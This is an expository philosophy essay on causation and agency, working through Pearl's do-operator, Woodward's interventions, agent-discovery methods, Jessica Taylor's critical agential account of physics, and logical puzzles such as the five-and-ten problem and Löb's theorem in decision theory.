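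These cases support a limited conclusion, because the time-reversed agents who disagree with us about which of two events is the cause may still agree that the two are connected. Ismael (2016), in *How do causes depend on us?*, distinguishes several ways a concept can depend on the people who use it. DeWitt argues that human concerns and practices help us identify causes, but that the causal relation itself is independent of any agent's perspective. DeWitt also argues that Price's case for the opposite view rests on an unacceptable premise. Evans, Milburn and Shrapnel describe a non-human agent that obeys the known laws of physics and has the mix of knowledge, ignorance and practical ability that Price's account requires. They argue that agents under the same constraints share a causal perspective. If their model works, causal concepts can depend on agents even though physics explains the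 agents.

### Pearl's do-operator

Pearl's do-operator defines manipulation precisely without mentioning agents. Pearl represents a system by a set of variables, each with an equation that determines its value from its direct causes and some random noise. The operation do(X = x) replaces the equation for X with X = x and leaves the other equations unchanged.

We can draw an arrow to each variable from each of its direct causes, or parents. If the arrows form no loops and the noise terms are independent of one another, the probability of a complete set of values is a product with one factor for each variable:

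P(v₁, …, vₙ) = Π P(vᵢ | paᵢ),

where paᵢ stands for the values of the parents of variable i. After do(X = x), X no longer depends on its parents, so its factor drops out:

P(v₁, …, vₙ | do(X = x)) = Π P(vᵢ | paᵢ), over every variable except X.

This holds for sets of values in which X is x, and all others get probability 0. Pearl calls the formula the truncated factorization.

Suppose that Z is a fair coin. X is 1 with probability 0.8 if Z is 1 and 0.2 if Z is 0, while Y is 1 with probability 0.9 if Z is 1 and 0.1 if Z is 0. X does not affect Y. (Z could be the air pressure, X the barometer needle and Y the rain.) The probability of a set of values is P(z) · P(x | z) · P(y | z), and do(X = 1) removes the middle factor:

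| Z | Y | Probability, together with X = 1 | Probability after do(X = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.36 | 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.04 | 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.01 | 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.09 | 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 |

The third column adds up to 0.5, which is the chance that X is 1. So P(Y = 1 | X = 1) is (0.36 + 0.01) / 0.5, or 0.74. But P(Y = 1 | do(X = 1)) is 0.45 + 0.05, or 0.5, which is also the unconditional chance that Y is 1. The two probabilities differ because seeing that X is 1 is evidence that Z is 1, while setting X to 1 is not.

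The probabilities alone do not determine the second answer. Suppose instead that X is the fair coin, that Z matches X with probability 0.8, and that Y depends on Z as before. Every combination of values is as probable as in the first system, but X now affects Y through Z, and P(Y = 1 | do(X = 1)) is 0.74. Someone could tell the two systems apart by setting X, but not by only watching the three variables. This is good support for Ramsey's link between causation and action. Pearl, however, takes the equations as basic, at least in the modelling sense, and derives the results of interventions from them. His formalism does not specify who or what replaces an equation, and Jessica Taylor draws on it in an account that starts from observation and action.

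Who replaces the equation matters when the agent is part of the system. The same numbers fit a version of the twin prisoner's dilemma in which X = 1 means the player cooperates, Y = 1 means her twin does, and Z is a disposition they share. With the payoffs used earlier, the evidential calculation gives 3 × 0.74, or 2.22, for cooperating and 5 × 0.26 + 1 × 0.74, or 2.04, for defecting. With the do-operator, cooperating is worth 1.5 and defecting 3. The do-operator deletes the equation that connects the player's choice to her disposition, but nothing in her situation breaks that connection. Menzies and Price's supposition that the act begins with her free choice has the same effect. If she drops that supposition because it is false, her agent probability is 0.74, and their definition implies that she causes her twin to cooperate.

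### Interventions without agents

Free action is not enough to replace an equation, though an agency theorist might say it is. Suppose an experimenter looks at Z and freely sets X to match it. Y is then 1 in 90 per cent of the cases in which X is 1, a stronger correlation than before, but X still has no effect on Y. Or suppose a doctor freely gives her patients a useless drug, and they recover because they expect to. Recovery is then correlated with taking the drug, although the drug does not cause it.

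Woodward's *Making Things Happen* (2003) excludes such cases with a definition that mentions neither agents nor freedom. A process is an intervention on X with respect to Y if:

- it causes X to take a certain value;
- it overrides the other causes of X, so that X no longer depends on them;
- it affects Y, if at all, only through X;
- it is statistically independent of any other cause of Y that acts by a route bypassing X.

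X causes Y if some possible intervention on X would change Y or its probability. An intervention must change X, override X's other causes, affect Y only through X, and be independent of anything that causes Y by another route. A doctor who gives patients a drug breaks the third condition if receiving it also gives them hope, because hope could itself affect their recovery. An experimenter breaks the fourth if what he does to X depends on another cause of Y. An intervention doesn't require an agent, since a falling branch that jams a barometer's needle can meet all four conditions.

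The definition uses the word "cause", so Woodward does not claim to reduce causation to anything else. It is still informative, because we can check whether something is an intervention on X without already knowing whether X causes Y. We do have to know how it affects X and whether it affects Y by another route.

Woodward keeps much of the agent-first case in his explanation of why we have the concept of causation. He argues that it is useful to people who already have a notion of correlation because it tells them which relations they can exploit. He also thinks that people treat their voluntary acts as interventions by default, usually with good results. A visitor who flips an unfamiliar switch and sees a lamp go on and off can conclude that the switch controls it, because her flipping rarely has anything to do with other causes of the light. An agent might understand only that its own acts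 have regular results, but full causal understanding includes the idea that the same relation can hold when other agents act and when nobody does. Woodward thinks the relation would exist even if we did not.

Price accepts that not every free act is an intervention. He compares this correction to a shop assistant's discovery that artificial light distorts the colour of a tie. We correct our first judgements without giving up the link between colour and sight. He still disagrees with Woodward about whether agency or intervention comes first. He thinks that if interventions were wholly independent of agents' perspectives, we would face a sceptical question about which way causation really runs in places like the region beyond the wormholes.

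Woodward treats human actions as events like any others, so his account can include an embedded agent. But it does not guarantee that her acts are interventions. In the twin prisoner's dilemma, the player's decision comes from the same disposition as her twin's, which violates the last condition for an intervention. A causal decision theorist who evaluates do(X = 1) is therefore evaluating a different event from the one that occurs when the player decides.

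### Finding agents by intervening

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) reverses the agency theory's order of definition. It takes variables and interventions as given and uses them to identify agents. It defines an agent as a system that would adapt its policy if its actions influenced the world differently. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit is an agent because it would choose another price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock that blocks a pipe is not an agent, because it would not change if the pipe were wider. A definition that considered only actual behaviour, and not interventions, might count the rock as an agent.

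Their smallest example is a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. The mouse chooses to go right or left (D). The floor is icy, so its final position (X) matches its choice with probability p = 0.75, and otherwise it slips the other way. The cheese is on the right with probability q = 0.9 and otherwise on the left, and U is 1 if the mouse gets it. The causal graph is D → X → U. Going right gets the cheese with probability pq + (1 − p)(1 − q), so the best direction depends on both numbers:

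| p | q | Chance of cheese, going right | Chance of cheese, going left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.9 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| 0.75 | 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.70 |

Kenton and colleagues add a "mechanism" variable for each of the three, which represents the rule that generates it. The rule for D is the mouse's policy, and the rules for X and U are set by p and q. An experimenter changes these rules over many trials, so that the mouse can learn about the change. The procedure then runs as follows:

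1. Change one variable at a time, hold the others fixed, and record what responds. This recovers D → X → U and shows that the mouse's policy responds to both p and q.
2. Make the reward independent of position, for instance by giving the mouse cheese half the time wherever it lands. It stops responding to p, so the ice mattered to it only because of the cheese. The response to q has no such explanation, because nothing in the graph lies downstream of U.
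3. Make the mouse's position independent of its choice. It now stops responding to q, so it had been responding because of what its choice could achieve.
4. Label D a decision and U a utility, because the policy responds to q for U's own sake and through D's effects. X is an ordinary chance variable.

In many physical systems, the rules are independent of one another. Countries differ in altitude, for example, but temperature depends on altitude in the same way in each of them. But the mouse's policy depends on the rule that governs something its action affects. On this account, that kind of dependence distinguishes an agent from other parts of a causal system.

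Kenton and colleagues prove that the procedure recovers the correct graph under five assumptions. One is that every agent maximises expected utility however the experimenter changes the rules, which is a strong assumption to make about a mouse. Another is that the experimenter can impose any deterministic rule on any variable by replacing its equation. The model therefore includes the mouse but not the experimenter.

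The definition can have surprising consequences. A thermostat would not adapt if someone replaced the heater with a cooler, so it is not an agent. But its designers would have built it differently had they known about the cooler, so the thermostat together with its design process is an agent. A reinforcement learning system (a program that learns by trial and error from rewards) is an agent while it is training, but the fixed policy that training produces generally is not. The robot that reads its own code is a borderline case. If it learns that Y has better effects than it had thought and takes Y, a modeller can describe this as a change of policy or as the same policy applied to a new observation. Neither description makes Y possible given the observations the robot actually had.

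The procedure also fails on some simple systems. If a human and a robot assistant share the same utility, it merges them into one agent. If Ann's act affects only Bob's payoff, while Bob's act affects both payoffs, it wrongly classifies Ann's decision as a chance variable. Ann's policy may still affect her own payoff, because Bob adapts to it, but the assumptions rule out agents who choose their policies for that reason. They seem to rule out someone who takes only one box in Newcomb's problem because the predictor responds to her policy.

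What counts as an agent's decision also depends on which variables the modeller includes. In a model with a blueprint for a thermometer, the thermometer built from it, and the correctness of its readings, the blueprint is the decision and correctness is the utility. If the modeller leaves out the blueprint, the thermometer becomes the decision, and if she leaves out correctness, the thermometer becomes the utility. Kenton and colleagues accept this and offer only practical advice on choosing variables. So they derive agents from interventions, but only relative to variables that somebody has already chosen.

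Two of the same researchers, Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt, later proved in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* (2024) that, for a class of decision problems, an agent that performs well under a wide enough range of changes to its environment must have learned an approximate causal model of that environment. Such a model represents which variables affect which.

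## Jessica Taylor's account of physics in terms of observation and action

Menzies and Price used agency to define causation but did not redefine the rest of physics. In 2020 Jessica Taylor, a former researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, tried to define physical law in terms of agency as well. She argues that the main decision theories begin with physics, use it to define the consequences of acts, and then define an agent as something that chooses acts for their consequences. Taylor instead starts with an agent, defines consequences in terms of what the agent can do and observe, and then defines physics in terms of those consequences.

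Taylor calls her account "critical agential". It is agential because it describes the world from the standpoint of an agent that can at least observe, think and act. She avoids the word "subjective" because a subject might observe without being able to act. It is critical in Karl Popper's sense, in which scientific theories are conjectures that people try to refute. Observations and actions are symbols from a finite list. Taylor takes the agent's freedom to choose among its actions as metaphysically basic.

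Taylor calls a hypothesis falsifiable for an agent if there is a policy by which the agent would discover that the hypothesis is false, if it is false. These falsification conditions specify what the hypothesis means for that agent. An agent may believe in things it cannot test, but Taylor does not claim to give such beliefs a precise meaning.

### A law that the agent can break

An agent with two actions, X and Y, can make the statement "I will take action X" false by taking Y. Taylor concludes that the statement cannot be a law. She then considers "I will take action f()", where f is a program that returns an action. The agent can run f and take the other action, which makes the statement false for any f that the agent can finish running before it has to act.

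The proviso matters for the robot that has read its own code. Suppose f is the robot's whole program and includes a step that runs f. Running f then requires running f again, without end, so the robot never gets an answer to contradict. Taylor's argument therefore does not show that the robot's program left more than one action possible.

One commenter therefore called Taylor's target a straw man. Determinists usually hold that some computable function fixes what an agent does, but they do not claim that the agent knows which function it is. The universe might be the only computer able to run that function, and might finish only when the agent acts. Taylor first wrote that she had contradicted "naive determinism", but now claims to contradict only "a certain strong formulation" of it. Another commenter pointed out that a second agent might predict the act correctly and keep quiet about it,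 which Taylor's argument also does not rule out.

A reply titled *Comments on A critical agential account of free will, causation, and physics* questions the step from "the agent may falsify this" to "this is not a law". Someone who believes that a closed box contains a pear can look inside, and will refute the belief if the box contains an apple. A reliable oracle could also refute it by reporting what she would see. Whether the belief is true depends on the fruit, not on her ability to look. A determinist can treat "I will take action X" in the same way. If the agent is going to take X, the statement is true and the agent will not refute it, whatever its abilities. So Taylor's argument works only for someone who already grants that both actions are open. Taylor states that assumption at the start, so the argument is not circular, but a determinist has no reason yet to share it.

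### Consequences, causes and laws

Suppose the agent believes "If I press the red button, I will immediately see a light." It can test this by pressing the button. Taylor adds that a finite conjunction of falsifiable statements is also falsifiable, so the agent can have a testable belief about two buttons, such as "Red gives a light and blue gives a sound." If the conjunction is false, at least one half is false, and pressing the corresponding button would reveal this, but the agent may press the other button instead and never find out.

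Taylor's definition therefore depends on facts about tests that nobody carries out. Suppose the agent presses blue. The statement "If I press red, I will see a light" would be automatically true if it were only about what actually happens, because the agent did not press red. To mean more than that, it has to be about what the agent would have seen if it had pressed red. Taylor takes such counterfactuals about the agent's own acts as basic, since she does not define them in other terms. She notes that standard utility theory also begins with actions that have consequences.

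She next considers a computer terminal at which the agent can type any number x and read whether f(x) is true or false. The hypothesis "f(x) is true for every x" is a simple scientific law. If it is false, the agent could refute it by typing some number. But the test works only if the terminal is connected to f. Taylor calls this a bridge condition, and says that it specifies what f is from the agent's point of view by distinguishing f from all other functions. If the agent types 7 and reads "false", it has refuted either the law or the bridge condition. It could test the connection with a second device, but that device would need its own bridge condition. So an agent always has to assume some connections between hypotheses and observations without testing them.

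Taylor next considers causation between external things. An agent who can strike a match and see the result can refute "If the match is struck, it will light immediately." An agent who cannot strike it has no policy that guarantees a test, though they might happen to see someone else strike it. The falsification conditions of a causal claim thus refer to an agent's abilities, which Taylor compares to Pearl's definition of causation by interventions. But her example does not fully define causation. If a hidden device were going to light the match at that moment anyway, the test would not refute the hypothesis, even though striking had no effect. The agent also has to consider "If I do not strike the match, it will not light." This pair of statements is falsifiable for the same reason as the pair about buttons, so Taylor can easily add the second statement.

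Her example of a physical law is constant gravity, which she describes as it appears in a single experiment. The agent chooses a whole number as the height of an object, in millimetres, say. The object falls, a camera records its height every millisecond to the nearest millimetre, and the agent later reads a printout. The law implies that after t milliseconds an object dropped from height h₀ will be at

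h(t) = h₀ − ½gt²,

or h₀ − 0.0049t² if g is 9.8 metres per second squared. If the agent chooses 1,000, the printout should give 951 after 100 milliseconds, 804 after 200, 559 after 300 and 216 after 400. An agent who trusts the camera can refute the law by finding a height for which the printout is wrong.

The agent can test the law at every height it can choose, but only in this apparatus and only to the camera's precision. If gravity differed on a distant mountain, every printout could still match the law, and no policy would expose the error. Universal constant gravity is therefore not falsifiable for this agent in Taylor's sense. It is falsifiable by Popper's weaker standard, which requires only that some possible observation would contradict a theory, because a printout that didn't match would contradict the universal law too. Since Taylor requires that the agent be able to discover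 any falsehood, the account gives precise content only to laws about the agent's own surroundings.

A commenter asked what happens if we replace the camera with a telescope and ask whether the Earth goes round the sun. The agent can still choose when and where to look, so it can test a law about the positions of the planets. But no one can move the sun to see whether the planets follow, so a causal claim about the sun's pull lacks the kind of falsification condition that the match example has. Menzies and Price had the same problem with earthquakes. Taylor can allow the agent to believe the claim, but her account of causation does not yet explain what that belief means.

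### Effectively running on a computer

So far the agent has tested laws about things outside itself. To see whether physical law can also apply to the agent, Taylor imagines a computer, C, and asks what it would mean for the agent to run on it. She treats C as a Turing machine, an idealised computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape by fixed rules. C receives input from a sensor such as a camera and sends output to an actuator such as a motor. It saves a complete history of its tape, internal states, inputs and outputs, and the agent can consult this history.

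The agent can use this history to test whether C follows the rules of a given program, although it cannot test how C would behave from a state that C never reaches. The hypothesis "I run on C" is a different one. Taylor gives two ways in which it could turn out to be false:

- There is a policy that the agent may adopt, and a time t, such that the agent would observe O at time t while C received a different input.
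- There is a policy that the agent may adopt, and a time t, such that the agent would take action A at time t while C produced a different output.

If neither is true, the agent "effectively runs on" C. The agent tests the hypothesis by following some policy until t, then comparing its observation and action with those in C's history.

This condition is strong because it must hold for every policy. Suppose a machine is playing back a recording that happens to match everything the agent does today. The agent does not effectively run on that machine, because the recording would not have matched if the agent had behaved differently. But the agent can follow only one policy today, and if that policy agrees with the recording, the test will not distinguish this machine from one the agent effectively runs on.

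The condition is also too weak in one respect. A second machine could receive a copy of everything C's camera records and copy every command C sends to its motor. Its inputs and outputs would match the agent's under every policy, so by this condition the agent would effectively run on it too, even though switching it off would not change the agent's behaviour. Taylor anticipates that her conditions may not capture everything that running on a computer means, so she adds the word "effectively".

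Taylor counts it as an advantage that an agent can effectively run on several computers at once, since this covers identical copies of a single agent. If both prisoners in the twin dilemma are copies with the same observations, the player effectively runs on both. Whatever the player does, she will find that the other computer did it too, and by Taylor's definition of causation her choice causes both acts. But a difference as small as the color of a cell wall breaks this result, because the two computers then receive different inputs and the player runs on only one of them. The definition does not cover players who merely reason alike.

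### Three attempts to find a contradiction

Taylor had shown that an agent can break the law "I will take action f()" by computing f() and then doing something else. She argues that an agent running on C cannot contradict C in the same way. To learn what C does at time t by simulation, the agent has to simulate C for t steps, and t has passed by the time it finishes. It therefore cannot know its action in time to act differently. Taylor concludes that if free will and determinism are compatible, this is because of limits on what the agent knows.

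This answer is sound for simulation, but people can sometimes predict a program without running it. If the first line of C's program makes it output X whenever a red lamp is on, anyone who reads that line knows what C will do when the lamp is on. An agent that runs on C and has read the line seems to know its action in advance, like the robot that has read its own code.

Her next attempt supplies the prediction from outside. A much faster computer runs a copy of C, finds out what the copy does at time t, and shows the result to C before t. Taylor objects that C's action now depends on what the fast computer shows it. The copy has to receive the same message as C, so the fast computer must choose the message before it knows the action that it is supposed to report. For two actions and two possible messages, there are four cases:

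| Agent's policy | After the message "X" | After the message "Y" | Messages that come true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always take X | X | X | "X" |
| Always take Y | Y | Y | "Y" |
| Do as the message predicts | X | Y | "X" and "Y" |
| Do the opposite | Y | X | none |

The last row shows that no message can be true for an agent that does the opposite of what the message predicts, so assuming that the message is always true would produce a contradiction. In the other three rows, the fast computer can try each message on the copy, find one that comes true and send it to C. The agent then knows what it will do before it acts, so ignorance no longer explains how the other action is open. Taylor could reply that the message is true only because the agent chose its policy, but the fast computer could also have worked out that policy from C's program. She claims only that the paradox does not stand "without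 further elaboration", and this case seems to provide that elaboration.

The last attempt concerns a familiar objection to theories in which mental events have physical effects. If an agent's action causes a motor to move, then either the action is a physical event or physics does not contain all the causes of physical events. On Taylor's definition, the agent's action causes the motor to move, but C's output seems to cause it too. She looks for a conflict between these causes by asking how the agent could intervene separately on C's output. At an earlier time u, the agent could build a circuit that will overwrite C's output at time t. The agent's decision at u then determines that output, and its action at t has no influence on it. Strictly, the agent in this case no longer effectively runs on C, or does so with one exception. If the agent builds no circuit, its action at t determines the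 output. Only one of these cases can occur, so the agent never sets the same output in two conflicting ways.

This removes the threat of contradiction but leaves the duplication. When there is no circuit, a physicist can explain the motor's movement by C's output alone, without a separate action by the agent. Taylor answers that physics exists to explain observations, and that someone who denies that there are any observers has nothing left to explain. Scientists also have to act to run experiments. This is a good reply to someone who denies that agents exist, but it doesn't answer a physicist who believes in agents and thinks that they are made of atoms.

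### Drescher's choice machine

Gary Drescher takes roughly that position in his book *Good and Real* (2006). Taylor finds his view systematic and compelling, and treats it as the main alternative to hers. Drescher describes a deterministic machine that contains assertions of the form "if the agent were to do X, then Y would probably occur", and that selects actions to pursue a goal. We can ask whether an assertion is true, whether another action would have achieved the goal, and whether the machine would have acted differently if it had contained some further assertion. If these questions have answers, Drescher calls the system a choice machine. It makes choices in the sense that it acts to achieve goals, even though its whole future was fixed when it started up.

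For example, a cleaning robot may contain the assertions that the left corridor leads to its charger and the right one to a staircase, so it goes left. If someone swapped the corridors in these assertions, it would go right and be wrong about where the charger was. An observer can establish all this without asking what the robot's situation is like from the inside. Kenton and colleagues similarly test for agents by looking for systems whose policies adapt to what their actions would achieve.

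Taylor calls Drescher's view of agency an outside view and her own an inside view. She rejects his claim that the future is already determined, because she thinks it describes the universe from no standpoint. She argues that the future is still open from the standpoint of an agent within the universe. She does not expect her predictions to differ from Drescher's for any experiment.

*puzzles for physicalists*, Taylor's sequel to the 2020 account, suggests another objection to Drescher. She observes that a hammer is something a person can swing to apply a lot of force at once, so whether an object is a hammer depends on who might use it. If we identify minds in the physical world by their functions, she asks, who is using them for those functions? Drescher's machine has "designated" goals, and on her view someone would have to designate them. A commenter replied that she had conflated two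 meanings of "function". A thing may perform a function for someone, or it may be of a kind that many materials can realise, and the second meaning requires no user.

Drescher and Taylor each leave something undefined that the other tries to explain. Drescher can say which physical systems make choices, but his questions about what would have happened if the machine had acted differently are the same ones that caused trouble for the robot. Taylor takes the possibility of acting differently as given, but she has no test for whether anything other than the agent itself is an agent.

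### What the agent is supposed to be basic to

Taylor argued that people can refer to things only from some standpoint. Replacing "the dog over there" with "the dog at these coordinates" may not identify a single dog, because a sufficiently large universe could contain a twin Earth with a dog at the same coordinates. A computer can use a fixed address to refer to itself without a catalogue of all the computers in the world. On this view, even "the physical world" has to mean the world we are in and observe. A commenter on the 2020 account complained that "basic" means more than one thing, and repeated the complaint about "fundamental" under the sequel. The commenter replied that Taylor's argument about reference was a point about language and knowledge, and that Taylor had gone on to treat standpoints as part of what exists.

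Taylor answered that "fundamental entity" is itself a reference, so what she had said about reference applies to it too. On her view, when someone speaks of "things as they are in themselves", either the phrase refers to something from a standpoint or it is unclear what it does. The commenter said that she had not shown this for all references, particularly references to classes of things. The commenter's position is stronger, because even if every description needs a speaker, it does not follow that the thing described depends on one. Taylor's argument supports the claim that agents are basic in the definitional sense, but not her claim that they are basic in the metaphysical sense.

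She has a better argument that does not depend on reference. Before chemistry, people knew water by drinking it and washing in it, and could not have defined it as H₂O. To discover that water is H₂O, people had to talk about both the familiar liquid and the chemical formula, and judge whether one fitted the other. Taylor thinks we are in the same position with imagination and other mental things, for which nobody has a good enough physical definition. A physicalist may believe that such definitions exist, but until someone finds them, a usable theory has to include terms that physics does not define. This is a practical reason to start from the agent, and it is compatible with agents being ultimately physical.

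Commenters also denied that falsification requires an agent. One thought that automatic recording devices could do most of physics. Taylor asked what makes something a recording device, since a rock also preserves traces of its past but contributes nothing to a theory unless somebody examines it. Elsewhere she considered the suggestion that agents in a deterministic universe can refute theories, for instance by dropping two different weights and seeing them land together. She answered that two theories disagree only if they predict different things in some possible situation, and that a determinist needs extra assumptions to appeal to alternative situations.

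Her point about recording devices is fair, but it shows only that science needs someone to interpret the results, not that this person could have run a different experiment. Her other point seems mistaken. Two formulas for a falling object disagree if they give different heights for the same starting height, and we can work that out on paper whether or not anyone is free to choose the starting height.

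The most probing challenge used the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by simple fixed rules. Suppose intelligent creatures evolve in such a grid. An outside observer could understand in purely mechanistic terms how they refer to things, consider alternatives and make decisions. If some of them insisted that free will was fundamental, the observer would know that they were confused. The challenge is to explain why we should think we are different.

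Taylor replied that the observer sees only a pattern of cells at each moment. To find creatures and decisions in it, the observer has to bring concepts such as "decision" from her own experience and judge which patterns fit them. Taylor is special to herself only because she sees through her own eyes and learns about the creatures indirectly, and the creatures could say the same about her. She would like a joint ontology that represents both standpoints and treats neither as special, but she thinks each party first has to understand its own standpoint.

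This is a reasonable account of how the observer gets her concepts. But if the finished map gives no agent a special place, agents come first when people construct the map and may not come first in the world. John Wentworth has made a related objection, that an agent is only an approximate summary of a physical process.

### Unfinished parts and later statements

Taylor acknowledged in 2020 that she had not proved her account consistent, though she had looked for paradoxes and found none that held up. She also called the account "near-solipsistic", because it contains a single agent that forms a picture of the world. It does not define what it means for another agent to exist, or for an agent to belong to an organisation that acts as a whole. Nor does it yet include imaginary standard agents, such as the sceptical mathematician whom a proof is meant to convince. The lack of other agents affects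 her account of physics, because scientists rely on experiments that other people performed. She allows that a scientific process can count as an agent, and that Robinson Crusoe could do science alone, but does not explain how several agents come to share one set of laws.

Taylor has since restated the view more cautiously but has not withdrawn it. In *puzzles for physicalists* she claims only that physicalism faces difficult puzzles, not that it is false, and she accepts that the puzzles may have other answers. In a later discussion of counterfactuals she repeated her assumption that an agent can make choices, since otherwise she saw no obvious reason to want a theory of decisions. She granted that this assumption might lead to contradictions. A participant replied that a complex agent could store, compare and revise decision theories even if its choices were only internal states affecting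 its outputs.

In the same discussion, Taylor named constructor theory as the best-known way to reconcile choice with physical causation, and mentioned that someone had noticed its similarity to her own approach. In constructor theory, the physicist David Deutsch aims to state the laws of physics as claims about which transformations are possible and which are not. A critic objected that Einstein's equations have solutions containing closed loops in time, which no such transformation could produce.

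Taylor also thinks a reconciliation requires a causal model that represents "my action" and "the action of the computer embodying me" separately, and distinguishes interventions on one from interventions on the other. She then considered an agent that knows its own source code, and proposed two ways to do without logically impossible worlds.

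## What an agent that knows its own source code could have done

Because the robot believed it could have taken Y, it considered a contradictory world, in which program A receives the same inputs and returns Y. In classical logic every statement follows from a contradiction, so in that world taking Y both makes the robot rich and destroys it. The robot therefore cannot use that world to find out what Y was worth.

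A logical counterfactual is a claim about what would have happened in a logically impossible world. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and elsewhere tried to make sense of them because they seemed hard to avoid. Functional decision theory depends on them, and the usual conditional probabilities are undefined for an act the agent knows it will not perform. An agent with limited computing power might reason about an impossible world for some time before finding the contradiction, much as a mathematician can explore a conjecture that later turns out to be false. Taylor objects that the method then works only as long as the agent does not think too hard, and doubts that anyone will find a general theory of it.

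One commenter replied that people keep a hypothesis in a sandbox, separate from the facts that contradict it. This works for a broken vase. We can imagine the vase whole by deleting the fact that it broke and anything that implies it, and Pearl's interventions make this edit precise. But "A returns X" follows from the text of A, so a robot that deletes this fact and keeps the text can derive the fact again. To imagine A returning something else, the robot would have to change the program.

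### Options that exist only before the choice

Taylor's first alternative is counterfactual nonrealism, the view that there is no fact about what would have happened if the agent had acted differently. The agent performs one sequence of actions and receives one sequence of observations. Before it acts, it has options only in the sense that it is uncertain which action it will take.

The agent can still reason with ordinary conditionals. "If Oswald did not kill Kennedy, someone else did" is an ordinary conditional, and it is true because somebody killed Kennedy. The counterfactual "If Oswald had not killed Kennedy, someone else would have" is a much stronger claim. The nonrealist agent uses only ordinary conditionals. It looks for true ones, such as "if I take X, I get at least 10", and takes the action with the highest guaranteed payoff.

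In classical logic, a conditional is true whenever its first part is false. Once the robot knows that it takes X, "if I take Y, I get a million dollars" and "if I take Y, I get nothing" are both true, so neither is useful for evaluating Y. Taylor thinks this leads to a kind of relativism, because a choice that is open from one agent's standpoint may be settled from another's, which makes it hard for one agent to judge whether another chose well. A commenter saw no problem, since the agent that knows more is more right. But an observer who knows that the robot will take X has only useless conditionals about Y, so on this view the best-informed judge is the least able to say whether X was a good choice.

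### Why a logical agent can take five dollars instead of ten

Vacuous conditionals can also mislead an agent before it acts. In the five-and-ten problem, an agent chooses between a five-dollar bill and a ten-dollar bill and cares only about money. Demski and Garrabrant give the agent a program that searches for proofs of statements of the form "if I take the five, I get x, and if I take the ten, I get y". If it finds a proof of such a statement with x greater than y, the agent takes the five. Otherwise, it takes the ten. The agent knows its own program and that of the universe, which pays out whichever bill the agent takes.

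We would expect this agent to take the ten. If it searches for long enough, it takes the five. The reason is Löb's theorem, which concerns systems of proof that can describe their own proofs. If such a system can prove "if P is provable, then P is true", it can prove P. With □P for "P is provable", this is

□(□P → P) → □P.

Let P be "if I take the five, I get 5, and if I take the ten, I get 0". The argument then runs as follows:

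1. Suppose P is provable. The agent finds a proof, sees that 5 is greater than 0, and takes the five.
2. It then gets 5, so the first half of P is true. The second half is true as well, because the agent does not take the ten.
3. So if P is provable, P is true. The agent can prove this too, since it has both programs.
4. By Löb's theorem, P is provable.
5. The agent finds the proof and takes the five.

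Demski and Garrabrant call this a spurious proof. The proof contains no logical mistake, and the agent will not discover from experience that its conclusion is wrong, because it never takes the ten and so never sees what the ten is worth.

Löb's theorem is not at fault. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014) uses it to show that two programs which read each other's code can cooperate. Each program cooperates if it can prove that the other does. If "both cooperate" is provable, each finds a proof and cooperates, so by Löb's theorem the statement is provable and both do cooperate. *Math for AI safety* (2026) points out that the programs need not be copies of each other and that an opponent cannot exploit them. These programs act on proofs about what their opponent actually does, whereas the five-and-ten agent acts on a conditional about something it does not do.

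Several repairs help only in part. An agent could search for any proofs about its actions, shortest first, and take the better action. It would then take the ten, because the genuine proof is short. But if the universe is replaced by a more complicated program with the same behaviour, the spurious proof may be shorter. Making the agent slightly unsure what it will do is also not enough. An agent that nearly always goes left might go right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits. It would then expect going right to be a disaster, because it associates going right with damage.

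Another repair is the "chicken rule", under which an agent that proves it will take an action takes a different one. This blocks the proof above but fails in the Troll Bridge puzzle, where a troll blows up the bridge if the agent crosses because of faulty reasoning. A similar argument from Löb's theorem then leads the agent to conclude that it should never cross, even though crossing is safe. An agent that occasionally acts at random can learn what the ten is worth, but it learns only the results of acting unpredictably. For example, a guard who steals once at random may go unpunished, but an employer who can read his code won't hire him if he steals habitually.

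One could also change the logic. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that several standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent when agents can reason about themselves, and proposes two that avoid the problem. A nonrealist would still have trouble, because once an agent knows what it will do, however it found out, every conditional about the other act is vacuously true.

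Demski thinks the nonrealist should instead replace these conditionals with conditional probabilities and, as Hájek suggests, treat those probabilities as basic. He claims that an agent that did this could avoid both the five-and-ten error and Troll Bridge. This seems the best form of nonrealism, but the agent's expectations about acts it never performs now have to be reasonable from the start, and nothing in the definition ensures that they are.

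### A different choice means a different program

Taylor had accepted counterfactual nonrealism but came to prefer another view, policy-dependent source code. On this view, the robot made a mistake by imagining a different action while keeping the observation "my code is A". A robot that takes Y after reading "A" has a different policy from one that takes X, and a single program cannot produce two policies. So if the robot had been disposed to take Y, it would have been running some other program, B, and would have read "B".

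Suppose program A always takes X and program B always takes Y, whatever they read. A robot whose policy is always to take X runs A, reads "A" as its source code, and takes X. Likewise, a robot whose policy is always to take Y runs B, reads "B", and takes Y. Both cases are consistent, and neither includes a robot that runs A and takes Y.

This also deals with the spurious proof. The agent uses the fact that its program returns "five" to prove that it will take the five. But if it accepts Taylor's view, it thinks it would be running a different program if it took the ten. The agent therefore learns nothing from the proof about what the ten is worth, and it does not need the chicken rule.

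The drawback is that what the robot reads about itself depends on what it is disposed to do afterwards. We normally assume that what an agent has seen so far depends only on what it has done so far. The physical past would also have to differ, because if the robot runs B, its programmers must have written B, and something must have led them to do so. Demski asked whether this merely pushes the contradiction further back. Taylor answered that the differences will eventually trace back, without contradiction, to different random events, initial conditions or laws of physics, or to a different location for the agent.

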